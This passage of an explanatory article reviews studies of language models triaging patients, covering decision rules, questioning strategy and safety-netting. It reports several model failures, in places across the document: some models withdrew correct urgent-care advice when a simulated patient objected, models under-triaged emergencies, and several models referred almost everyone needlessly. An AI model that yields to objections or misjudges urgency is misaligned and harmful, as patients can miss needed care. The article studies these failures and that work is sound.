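The two halves of the table measure different outcomes. For the complete notes, the outcome was whether the child had the injury. For the real notes, it was whether GPT-4o inferred from the text that the patient had had the recommended scan. A sensitivity of 68.3% therefore doesn't mean that the program missed a third of injuries. Xiang and colleagues describe the program's behaviour as conservative because it avoids unneeded scans, but it is riskier for a person whose injury nobody has ruled out.

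Newer models read professional notes well. In *Evaluating human–large language model interaction in clinical prediction rule calculation*, Narang, Devisetti and colleagues (2026) tested a model's ability to apply four rules for injured children to emergency doctors' notes. It assigned the correct risk category in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the rule, and found 34 errors that human reviewers had made. But a parent's messages are harder to use, because a doctor who writes such a note has already examined the child and knows which findings matter.

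A language model can do surprisingly well using its own judgement. Cesur, Halici and Kurtoglu (2026), in *Large Language Model Decision Support for Cranial CT in Pediatric Head Trauma*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the recorded findings of 819 children who had received head scans, without telling it to use any rule. They also applied PECARN, the main US rule for scanning children with head injuries. The counts for PECARN follow from the published rates.

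| | ChatGPT 5.2 | PECARN |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Specificity | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Children cleared | 289 | 130 |
| Cleared children with a bad outcome | 13 | 11 |

Here, the model cleared more than twice as many children as PECARN and missed only two more cases. However, the researchers reconstructed PECARN from old records and used a broader outcome than the rule predicts, including any admission to intensive care. Other studies have measured PECARN's sensitivity at 96% to 100%. The study also included only children whose doctors were worried enough to order a scan.

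The model's individual mistakes are more worrying than its average performance. Of the 13 children it wrongly cleared, eight needed emergency surgery and two died. Three had an alertness score below 14 out of 15. PECARN clears a child of any age only if mental status is normal, according to *Pediatric head trauma algorithm for head CT decision-making in the emergency department*, so a program that applied the rule correctly would not have cleared those three.

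*Evaluation of ChatGPT-5 for CT Imaging* (Lampros, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for ChatGPT-5.1, one that told it to act as an emergency doctor and one based on rules. The patients were adults whom the Canadian CT head rule had already flagged, so the study cannot show whether the model recognises people the rule would clear.

The evidence on ankles is thinner. *ChatGPT-o1 Preview Outperforms ChatGPT-4 as a Diagnostic Support Tool* (Hosseini-Monfared, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) compared two models, both now old, with orthopaedic surgeons on questions about ankle pain. The models answered 8% to 10% of the questions incorrectly, but the study did not ask them to apply the Ottawa rule. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, a randomised trial, built the rule into the software clinicians use to order X-rays. Documented adherence to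 the rule improved, and the use of foot X-rays improved modestly. Clinicians examined the ankle and entered the findings themselves.

### What medical calculators show about programs

Researchers have compared the designs more directly on medical calculators, which include point scores such as the Wells score and formulas for doses and kidney function. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a small model trained for the task. Across 1,100 cases, the answer was right 69.5% of the time when the model did everything itself, and 86.7% of the time when it only extracted the values and a program did the calculation.

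That still left 146 wrong answers. In 80 of them, the model had extracted at least one value wrongly. In the other 66, the extracted values were right and the error came from the program or how it presented the answer. GPT-5.5 had written the programs, and each had been checked on only eight examples. One was meant to convert a dose of hydrocortisone into another steroid. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" first, found it inside "hydrocortisone" and used the wrong conversion, giving 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

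People make such errors too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the calculators that came with a widely used test set. In one calculator, "liver disease" was misspelled, so no patient who had it got the points for it. The score still looked normal, so users had no sign of the error.

Krohn-Grimberghe also found that putting the calculator's rules in the prompt raised a mid-range model's accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%. With the same rules and access to software tools, GPT-5.2 solved 140 of the 198 cases that the mid-range model got wrong with its best prompt. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved the cases the mid-range model got right, its accuracy would be about 95%.

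Strong models may therefore gain little accuracy from a separate program, especially with a rule as short as Ottawa's, which needs no arithmetic. The program's remaining advantages are that it always gives the same result for the same findings and lets a reviewer tell a misread finding from a misapplied rule. It does not improve the findings themselves. Similarly, *From Scores to Steps* (2025) reports that running calculators' arithmetic as code removed about 83% of arithmetic errors, but extraction remained a bottleneck.

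### True, false and unknown

A program that stores only "true" and "false" has to put something in the box for a finding that nobody has asked about. The safe solution is a third value, *unknown*, which combines with the others as follows:

- "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.
- "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown.

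For an ankle X-ray, the Ottawa rule is then:

pain around the ankle bones **and** (outer bone tender **or** inner bone tender **or** (could not take four steps straight after the injury **and** cannot take four steps now))

Suppose someone writes that the outside of their twisted ankle is swollen and sore, but they walked home on it. The assistant asks them to press along the outer bone, and it hurts.

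| | After the first message | After one question |
|---|---|---|
| Pain around the ankle bones | true | true |
| Outer bone tender | unknown | true |
| Inner bone tender | unknown | unknown |
| Could not take four steps straight after | false | false |
| Cannot take four steps now | unknown | unknown |
| **Result with three values** | **unknown** | **X-ray** |
| **Result if "unknown" counts as "absent"** | **no X-ray** | **X-ray** |

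After the first message, a program that treats "not mentioned" as "absent" clears this person, even though nobody has asked them to press on the bone. The three-valued program reports that it has no result yet.

The rule also determines which questions the assistant still needs to ask. Because the person walked home, they don't meet the weight-bearing criterion even if they can't walk now, so the assistant can skip that question. Once the outer bone is found to be tender, checking the inner bone can't change the result. If a finding is still unknown after the assistant has asked, the developer has to decide separately what advice to give.

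An assistant that occasionally forgets to ask a question can miss many more fractures. In the made-up group of 1,000 people with injured ankles, suppose the assistant forgets to ask about tenderness in one conversation in ten, and that tenderness is the only finding in 60% of the people the rule should flag. If the assistant counts tenderness as absent whenever it forgets to ask, it wrongly clears about 39 of those people, nine of whom have a fracture. The share of cleared people who have a fracture rises from 0.9% to 3.1%.

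Some published programs mistakenly treat missing information as a normal finding. Xiang and colleagues published a program for NEXUS, a rule for neck imaging after an injury, that counts each of the five findings as absent if the record does not contain it. It returns "Imaging not necessary" for an empty record. *pecarn_head_injury_rule*, a public program for PECARN, assumes that a child did not lose consciousness and is behaving normally unless the user enters something else.

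Whether a missing answer leads to more care or less can depend on how the developer words the finding. A program can faithfully store the PECARN item on mental status as either "altered mental status" or "normal mental status". If it counts a finding as absent when the answer is missing, the first wording makes it treat the child as alert, while the second stops it from clearing the child.

For point scores, the program needs a range instead of a third value. Suppose someone has two points on the Wells score for a clot in the leg, but no clinician has yet judged the item that can subtract two. Their score is between 0 and 2. Since the cut-off is 1, the program cannot yet call them low-risk. If the whole range fell on one side of the cut-off, the missing item would not affect the result.

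In a nurse guideline, the first "true" determines the level of care only if every question above it is false. Suppose a caller has been vomiting for two days, which calls for a visit within 24 hours. Fainting would call for an ambulance, but nobody has asked about it. A program that treats fainting as absent recommends the visit. A program that uses three values (true, false and unknown) reports that the caller needs at least a visit within 24 hours, and possibly an ambulance, depending on whether they fainted.

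This approach works only if the model records "unknown" when the person hasn't given enough information for an answer. A developer can require the model to store the person's own words beside each "true" or "false", and have the program change any answer without such words to "unknown". This will not catch every misreading, but it stops the program from treating a symptom as absent just because the person didn't mention it.

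### How errors show up in the log

Each design fails in its own way, and some failures are much easier to find afterwards than others.

| Design | Error | What a reviewer finds in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Free judgement | Clears someone who reported a danger sign | The sign and the wrong advice, with no step in between to correct |
| Free judgement | Refers almost everyone | Replies that each look reasonable, but a very high share of urgent advice overall |
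| Rule in the prompt | Changes an item, such as "both" to "either" | An explanation that differs from the rule's text |
| Rule in the prompt | Skips an item | No answer for that item, if the developer required one for each |
| Separate program | Uses the wrong rule | A rule whose name does not fit the complaint |
| Separate program | Misreads the person | A stored finding that contradicts their words |
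| Separate program | Counts an unasked finding as absent | "False" with no question or answer to support it |
| Separate program | Has a bug | Correct findings and a wrong result, repeated in every similar case |
| Separate program | Has no rule for the problem | A danger sign in the message, but no rule that applied |

Jagga and colleagues describe real messages that TRACE missed. A pregnant woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe high blood pressure, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she was in another group. The clinicians' remedy was to widen the rule. Another woman wrote that nine months had passed and so had her due date, but TRACE's vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy.

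The system also raised false alarms. One woman asked what to do if a baby has swelling on its lungs in the fifth month of pregnancy, and the model recorded that she herself had difficulty breathing. The rules were right, so the engineers had to correct the extraction. Another woman was still bleeding a month after a caesarean, and an overly broad rule classified her case as an emergency. If the model had decided without rules, all four cases would have looked much the same in the log, as a wrong answer with a plausible explanation.

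Even when a separate program applies the rule, a language model usually still writes the reply and can change the advice. The program may return "no X-ray needed" and the model may add that going to hospital would be safest anyway, which turns the advice back into blanket escalation. The model could also soften "go now" into "consider seeing someone". The log should therefore record both the program's result and the final reply, so that software can compare them and stop a reply that recommends a different level of care.

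## Choosing between a question, conditional advice and a referral

A program can apply a rule correctly and still return "unknown" because the person has not yet given enough information. The assistant then has four options for what to write next.

| Reply | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Ask a question | The person can give an answer that could change the advice, and it is safe to wait for it |
| Give conditional advice ("go now if…") | The advice depends on something that may happen later, or that the person should act on without waiting for a reply |
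| Refer | A red flag is present, or the risk would stay above the threshold whatever the remaining answers were |
| Support self-care | The risk would stay below the threshold whatever the remaining answers were |

A reply can combine these, but the person can only do one thing first, so the assistant has to make clear which.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant recommends emergency care when a person's risk of having a condition is above 0.5%, and it has one question left. Of people with the condition, 90% would answer "yes", and so would 20% of people without it. If the person's risk is 1% beforehand, a "yes" raises it to 4.3% and a "no" lowers it to 0.13%. The two answers lead to different advice, so the assistant should ask.

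If the risk starts at 8%, even a "no" leaves it at 1.1%, and the assistant should refer without asking. If it starts at 0.05%, a "yes" raises it only to 0.2%, and home care is right either way. The question can change the advice only if the starting risk is between about 0.1% and 3.9%. These limits come from dividing the odds at the threshold (0.005) by the likelihood ratio for each answer, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 for "yes" and 0.1 ÷ 0.8 for "no".

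Several answers together can change the estimated risk more than one answer alone, so the assistant should stop asking questions only when no combination of the remaining answers could change the advice.

### The order of questions

An assistant should ask about red flags first, because a person who has one needs care now. It should then check that the rule covers the person, since there is no point in having them press on their ankle if it doesn't. Last, it should ask about the findings the rule uses, starting with the one most likely to determine the result.

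Suppose someone writes that they twisted an ankle on the stairs an hour ago and asks whether to go to hospital. The conversation could go like this.

| The assistant asks about | The person reports | What this settles |
|---|---|---|
| A bent, cold, pale or numb foot, an open wound, or any other injury | None of these | There is no red flag, and no second injury to complicate the picture |
| Age, pregnancy, alcohol, and any condition that reduces feeling in the feet | Aged 41, none of the others | The Ottawa ankle rule covers them |
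| Taking four steps straight after the injury | They managed it with a limp | The weight-bearing item is ruled out |
| Pressing on the outer and inner ankle bones, with a picture of where | Neither hurts | The rule does not call for an ankle X-ray |
| Pain in the middle of the foot, the heel or just below the knee | None | The rule for foot X-rays does not apply, and neither do the injuries the rule leaves out |

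After the fifth answer, no further question would change the assistant's advice, so it recommends home care. If the outer bone had hurt, the assistant would have stopped at the fourth question and advised an X-ray.

This example assumes the developer has tested the rule on self-reported findings. In the Bristol study, every patient who examined their own ankle reported at least one finding, so the last row may apply to few real conversations.

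Five questions are also a lot to ask. If one person in ten gives up at each question, only 59% reach the advice. This is another reason to ask about red flags first and to stop as soon as the result is settled.

### How often models ask

The dizziness example at the start comes from CARE-Bench, which Hua and colleagues built to test whether models choose the right kind of reply at each point in a conversation. They turned 500 cases from medical dialogues and consultations into short sequences of patient messages. At each round, the model receives only what the patient has said so far. The correct reply is to ask for information, support self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care.

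The study tested 11 models on 269 rounds held back for testing. In 74 of these rounds, the right reply was a question. The models asked one in only 19.0% of those rounds when given just the patient's words, and in 33.5% when given a short prompt to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment before they had enough information.

The true rates of asking questions may be somewhat higher. Each reply received a single label, so one that recommended a clinic and then ended with a question could count as a referral. The researchers also capped replies at roughly 225 words and estimate that this may have affected 14% of the unprompted replies. Questions often come at the end, where a cap would remove them. The prompt also didn't tell the models to ask questions, though a developer could easily add that instruction.

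With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro made opposite kinds of error. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Professional care was right, but the model did not advise it | 8 of 146 | 93 of 146 |
| A question or self-care was right, but the model advised professional care | 70 of 123 | 18 of 123 |
| Urgent care was right, but the model did not advise it | 5 of 51 | 19 of 51 |
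| Urgent care was not right, but the model advised it | 36 of 218 | 13 of 218 |

At the threshold for any professional care, GPT-5.5 had 85 fewer misses than Gemini Pro and 52 more unneeded referrals, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is at least as bad as an unneeded referral. Blanket referral would prevent GPT-5.5's eight remaining misses but add 53 unneeded referrals, which is preferable if one considers a miss more than about seven times as bad as an unneeded referral.

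That ratio would probably be higher among real users, since more than half of the test rounds called for professional care. Some of the "misses" are also mild, because they include cases where a model asked another question when it should have recommended an appointment.

The short prompt produced the same trade-off in GPT-5.5, reducing misses from 34 to eight but raising unneeded referrals from 53 to 70. Telling a model to be safe mostly changes which error it makes. Asking a question can reduce both errors, because the answer gives the model information it did not have. Of the 123 rounds in the table's second row, 74 called for a question.

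One weakness is that GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the replies, although people reviewed the cases and a sample of the classifications. One reviewer agreed with 95% of the sampled classifications and another with 85%. The second reviewer disagreed most about replies that were cut off or began with a question, so how often the assistants asked questions is among the less certain results.

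### How much asking is enough

In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's health AI team describe good triage as asking two or three targeted questions and connecting the answers with the patient's other risks before recommending a level of care. They also want the assistant to ask one question at a time.

Ten models each had 1,200 conversations with a simulated patient. The models could book appointments, request prescriptions and look up the patient's details. The share of conversations that met the minimum standard for triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but they did worse when the request looked administrative, such as a refill for someone who takes several medicines and is getting worse.

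Triage scores also varied with the simulated patient's manner, and were lowest when the patient was terse, stoic or sceptical and therefore volunteered little. Some of the weakest models also withdrew a correct recommendation for urgent care when the patient objected. An objection doesn't lower the person's risk, but it is a reason to explain the advice again or to ask what is stopping them from getting care.

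These scores measure whether a conversation looked like good triage. There were no real patients, so nobody knows whether the questions led to better care. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did the scoring and also received the two highest overall scores. On a sample of 75 conversations, their triage scores were within one point of clinicians' scores on a five-point scale 84% of the time, which is reassuring, but some favouritism is still possible.

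A fixed number of questions is a reasonable target for a test, but an assistant should adjust the number to the case. It should tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance without asking anything first, while the ankle conversation required five questions. For a prescription refill, one question about new or worse symptoms may be enough.

In another line of research, the model judges whether it has enough information to answer. *KnowGuard* (2025) describes MediQ, a 2024 framework in which an uncertain model holds back its answer and asks a follow-up question. It criticises tests of this kind for relying on multiple-choice questions, since patients do not supply a list of possible answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking the patient from handing the case to a clinician. A test that records only whether the model held back misses this difference, although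 a question may take a minute and a referral may mean a trip to hospital.

Its test is still simpler than a real conversation. The model picks one hidden item from a case record and receives the recorded answer, whereas an assistant has to think of the question and the person may not know the answer. Letting the model judge its own uncertainty is also risky because its confidence may have little to do with whether it is right.

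### Whether models use the answers

Asking a question helps only if the answer affects the advice. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models conversations between emergency department nurses and patients. The models first received only the opening exchange about the main complaint, then four progressively longer versions of the conversation. Each time, they assigned one of five urgency levels using a standard triage algorithm included in the prompt.

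The researchers measured agreement with the correct level using a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the patient's complete written record. They scored lower at every stage when given the conversation, and their scores hardly improved after the opening exchange. Deleting the opening changed the results throughout, but deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference.

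In a second test, the models and three clinicians were given the same 50 conversations and could wait for more of each one before choosing a level. The models usually decided earlier than the clinicians. The best model reached an agreement of 0.295, compared with 0.887 to 0.943 for the clinicians. Since the clinicians did so well, the conversations must have contained the necessary information.

When asked for that information, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both picked out red flags from the later parts of the conversations, and found more of them in sicker patients. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level typically fell during the conversation to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. These results come from different models, so it is plausible but not fully established that models extract evidence without using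 it.

CARE-Bench seems to suggest the opposite. On its public test cases, the prompted models were right in 58% of all rounds but in 74% of final rounds, when the patient had disclosed everything. Part of the reason is that final rounds rarely call for a question, and the models are worst at asking questions. CARE-Bench also puts the patient's information in one message, without the nurse's side of the conversation.

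The nurse study resembles home use less closely. Most of its conversations were written by language models. Its lower urgency levels depend on how many kinds of test or treatment a patient will need, so an error in those levels does not always mean wrong advice for someone at home. Still, the study suggests that a model may not take the answers into account even when its prompt includes a protocol and an instruction to "ask questions first".

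Switching on the models' reasoning modes did not solve the problem. Combining several models probably would not either, because their outputs agreed with each other more than with the correct answer. A more promising approach is to store each answer as a finding and apply the rule to the whole set, as a separate program does. The models scored better on complete written records, which is consistent with this idea, but Srirag and colleagues did not test it.

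### What conditional advice can and cannot do

Assistants often give conditional advice where a question would be better. Conditional advice works even if the person never replies, and it covers later changes, but it leaves the person to do the triage.

The reply to "I feel dizzy" mixed self-care advice, a warning to call 911 and questions, and someone whose dizziness began ten minutes ago could reasonably act on any of them first. Hua and colleagues think the reply should have included only the questions and brief precautions. If the person then mentions weakness on one side, they need an ambulance. If they skipped a meal, recovered quickly and have no red flags, brief self-care advice may be enough.

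In a more serious example from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a simulated patient takes metoprolol for ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries limit the heart's blood supply. The patient sometimes gets chest tightness, sleeps badly and asks whether the cause is anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety and that the patient should seek emergency care for new or severe chest pain, shortness of breath, fainting or cold sweats.

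The case comes from a collection of errors described in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). A language model flagged possible errors in simulated consultations, and medical experts confirmed 211 of the 299 they checked. The confirmed error in this case was putting anxiety first and delaying urgent safety instructions for someone with known heart disease and new chest tightness.

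The match is imperfect, because the patient wrote "sometimes" and not "new". But the assistant could have settled that by asking whether the tightness was there now, whether it had changed, and whether it came on with exertion or at rest. Instead it left the patient to decide whether the tightness counted as "new or severe chest pain". Someone who already believes the cause is anxiety will probably decide it does not.

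For this patient, reassuring answers would affect only how soon they need care. Experts confirmed similar errors in the advice given to two other patients with heart disease and daily chest tightness. One was told to see a cardiologist in four to six weeks, and the other to check in with a doctor. If the tightness is present now, the assistant should advise calling an ambulance. Otherwise, the patient still needs a prompt medical assessment.

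Having a model check its own advice may not be a reliable way to catch such replies. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models that agreed more with their own earlier output also tended to repeat more of the confirmed mistakes. This pattern held between models but not within any one of them, so it may have other causes.

In another confirmed error, the assistant listed red flags to watch for in future but gave no advice about the chest tightness the patient was already having every day. CARE-Bench's coding rules avoid this confusion because under them, conditional advice changes what the person should do now only if the trigger is already present. A developer can apply the same distinction by having the assistant ask about symptoms the person may have now and give conditional advice for symptoms that may come later.

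The exception is a red flag so urgent that the person should not wait for the assistant's next message. The first reply can then include both a question and one line of conditional advice. A made-up example shows why this can be better than either alone. Suppose 1,000 people write about a symptom and 20 of them need emergency care. One in five never replies to a question. Among those who do reply, direct questions identify 95% of emergencies and wrongly flag 5% of non-emergencies. People who judge a list of warning signs themselves recognise 80% of emergencies and wrongly flag 10% of non-emergencies.

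| First reply | Emergencies that go to hospital | Other people who go |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional advice only | 16 of 20 | 98 |
| A question only | 15 of 20 | 39 |
| A question and one line of conditional advice | 18 of 20 | 59 |

The last row assumes that people who answer the question wait for the assistant's advice, and that everyone else relies on the conditional line. Adding the conditional line to the question finds three more emergencies and sends 20 more people who did not need to go. This is better overall if missing an emergency is more than about seven times as bad as an unneeded visit. The conditional line is even more useful if the sickest people are the least likely to reply.

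Advice about when to seek emergency care has to be short and specific, or it becomes another blanket referral. "Call an ambulance now if your face is drooping or one arm is weak" is more useful than "if it is severe" because it names signs the person can check, while people differ in what they call severe.

### When to refer without asking

If the first message contains a red flag, asking a question delays care for no benefit. In one case Proniakin and colleagues describe, a patient was having more seizures after abruptly stopping diazepam, and the model asked further questions when it should have acted. In another, a patient with diabetes had worsening seizures and confusion, and the model took a long history before addressing low blood sugar or rescue medication.

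The same applies when ordinary symptoms and circumstances together put the risk above the threshold. Experts wanted an urgent in-person assessment for a woman who had recently given birth and reported chest tightness, a racing heart and trouble taking a full breath. A clot in the lung and heart failure are both possible after childbirth, and no answer she could type would make either unlikely enough for her to stay at home.

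Some people cannot give reliable answers, such as someone who writes confused messages after a head injury. If nobody else is there to answer, the assistant should refer them.

The assistant can still ask questions after the referral. Once it has told someone to call an ambulance, for example, it can usefully ask whether they are alone or whether the door is unlocked. But the advice must come first and must not depend on the answer.

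A referral also needs a definite time. Mancoridis and Hitzig include the case of a patient whose seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week. The model called this a red flag and told the patient to contact their neurologist "today or tomorrow". Offering tomorrow as an option was a confirmed error, which the experts considered unsafe because such an increase requires contact with a neurologist the same day or a visit to the emergency department.

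### What to say after a negative result

After clearing the person with the twisted ankle, the assistant should say only that a fracture needing treatment is unlikely, since they may still have a bad sprain. It should then explain how to look after the ankle at home and finish with the safety-netting.

For the ankle, that could mean going to hospital the same day if the foot turns cold, pale or numb, and having the ankle checked if it has not improved after five to seven days, as the Canadian researchers advise. The second instruction matters because some missed fractures fail to improve without ever getting worse, so a patient told only to "come back if it gets worse" would not know to return.

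Safety-netting works like a second test with its own false-alarm rate. In the made-up group of 1,000 injured ankles, the rule clears 343 people, three of whom have a fracture. Suppose two of those three and 68 of the 340 people without a fracture are still in pain after a week and have the ankle checked. That is 34 unneeded visits for each fracture found, compared with 113 if the assistant had sent all 343 for an X-ray on the first day.

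The result is a week's delay for two people and a missed fracture for the third. This is probably acceptable for an ankle injury, but it would not be for bleeding inside the skull. In the Canadian trial, all ten patients whose fractures were found later healed without lasting effects.

None of these studies measured how often people follow a chatbot's safety-netting advice, or whether they do so in time. The Yorkshire telephone records don't show this either, because they don't indicate whether callers who went to hospital after self-care advice were following the call handler's instructions. People misread chatbots' replies often enough that developers should test whether users can repeat the instructions correctly.

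Patients can also need ordinary care after a negative result. Proniakin and colleagues describe a patient with recurrent chest tightness for whom a model ruled out the immediate red flags and then suggested a check-up in one to two months. The experts agreed that the patient did not need emergency care, but wanted the check-up within one to two weeks.

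## Testing the assistant against blanket referral

An assistant that asks sensible questions and words its advice clearly may still do worse than one that sends everybody to hospital. Researchers can compare the two policies by trying both on the same cases, or on similar groups of people, and counting the errors each one makes.

### What a fair test reports

Overall accuracy is a poor summary because it counts a missed stroke and an unneeded appointment as equal errors, and because it changes with the mix of cases. A fair test reports the rates of under-triage and over-triage separately for each level of urgency. It compares them with the results of referring everyone, to show whether the assistant's questions improve on blanket referral, and with the results of the human triage people would otherwise get. Human triagers also make mistakes, as they did in NHS 111 calls about COVID-19.

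*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) is a good model for reporting. Its main outcome is the share of emergencies that a chatbot rated at any lower level of urgency, and it reports both over-triage and under-triage at each level. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify mistakes, because they reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

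A developer also can't assume that adding rules makes an assistant safer. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted language model with a rule-augmented version on 10,030 emergency department records. The correct answer was the patient's level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

| | Prompted model | Rule-augmented model |
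|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients placed at level 3 or lower | about 2% | 45.1% |

Per 100 patients, adding the rules prevented about two cases of over-triage but caused almost 17 more cases of under-triage. When the researchers ran 40 written cases 20 times each, the model with the rules gave each case the same urgency level every time, and its replies scored better on a readability formula. A developer who tested only consistency and readability would have picked this less safe version. Clinicians, however, rated the replies from the model without the rules as clearer.

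### The ChatGPT Health study

The best-known test of a consumer assistant is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The 52% and 65% error rates that Lin reports come from this test. The team, mostly at Mount Sinai in New York, ran it on January 9–11, 2026, days after ChatGPT Health launched.

Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians agreed on the right level of care for each of the 60 vignettes. Half had one correct level. The rest were borderline, with two neighbouring levels acceptable.

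The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. This gave 16 combinations and 960 responses in all. In every message, the researchers told the assistant to use only the information given and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first.

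The table shows the 480 responses to vignettes with one correct level. Some counts follow from the published percentages.

| Correct level | Responses | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 83 (64.8%) |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 8 (6.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 2 (1.2%) | 35 (21.9%) |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 33 (51.6%) | – |

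Over-triage of the home-care cases was 34% when the message included measurements and 95% when it didn't. Most people at home have no blood test results to include.

It is less clear how much this over-triage matters. The 35 over-triaged responses in the third row must have recommended the emergency department, because it is the only level above theirs. This contradicts Healthcare Brew (2026), which reports that ChatGPT Health sent nobody without an emergency there. However, 22 of the 35 concerned one case of sudden weakness on one side of the face. The correct diagnosis was Bell's palsy, which is not an emergency but can look like a stroke. Healthcare Brew's claim may be true of the home-care cases, where the extra care was typically a doctor's appointment. One scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, accounts for 31 of the 83 over-triaged home-care responses, and some doctors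 would probably also want to see that patient.

Reassurance from another person changed the advice only in borderline cases. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the message included such a comment and in 8 of 240 when it didn't. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was 13% with the comment and 18% without, a difference that could easily be chance. So such comments don't explain the missed emergencies. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

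The researchers also checked whether a banner for the US suicide crisis line appeared in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario it appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms and history, but never when the message added measurements, which should not have removed the warning. The banner appeared in 17% of responses to the three highest-risk scenarios and 20% of responses to the other four. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but these rates look closer to random.

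The study's counts can be used to compare ChatGPT Health with blanket referral, although the study did not do so. Sending everyone in the table to the emergency department would have caught the 33 missed emergencies but added about 381 unneeded visits. Blanket referral is therefore better for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about 12 times as bad as an unneeded visit.

That figure applies only to this set of cases, in which 13% of the responses concerned emergencies. If emergencies made up 1% of real conversations and the error rates stayed the same, blanket referral would be better only above a ratio of about 176. Anyone can redo this calculation for their own users, but only if the study reports errors by level rather than just overall accuracy.

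### Where the 52% comes from

The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, which describe two patients. One is a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Emergencies under-triaged | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
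|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% under-triage rate is the average of two cases. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack 88% of the time and the ketoacidosis 16% of the time.

The last row was added because a referee objected to the small number of emergencies. According to the published peer reviews, the researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including these responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192), but the headline figure stayed at 52%. Which figure is closer to real use depends on what share of emergencies are obvious from the first message, which neither set of vignettes can show. Nadkarni told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice,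 studies warn*, 2026) that the assistant had difficulty with cases involving an "element of time", where it misjudged how long a patient could wait.

The same referee pointed out that the 16 combinations hardly changed the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the assistant 960 times. Testing 16 versions of one asthma attack shows a lot about how the assistant handles that case, but little about how it handles other emergencies.

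Some news coverage exaggerated the result further. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* states that ChatGPT under-triaged more than half the cases it was given. ChatGPT under-triaged in 43 of its 480 responses to the clear cases, or 9%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a lower bound, since real users write messier and less complete messages. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because fuller information did not help in emergencies, where ChatGPT Health did slightly worse with measurements (56% under-triaged) than without them (47%). Real users do leave things out, as the Oxford trial showed, but they can also answer questions, which this test did not allow.

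### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes. They used only the basic version of each vignette, without the 16 variations, and varied the format of the question and answer. In one format, the models got the original prompt word for word. In two others, the models got the same facts rewritten as a patient might put them, and replied freely in one and with a single letter in the other.

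The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency department in the four emergency vignettes. Two language models judged the free-text replies, and where their judgments differed, the table gives both counts.

| | Original prompt | Patient's wording, free reply | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
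| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

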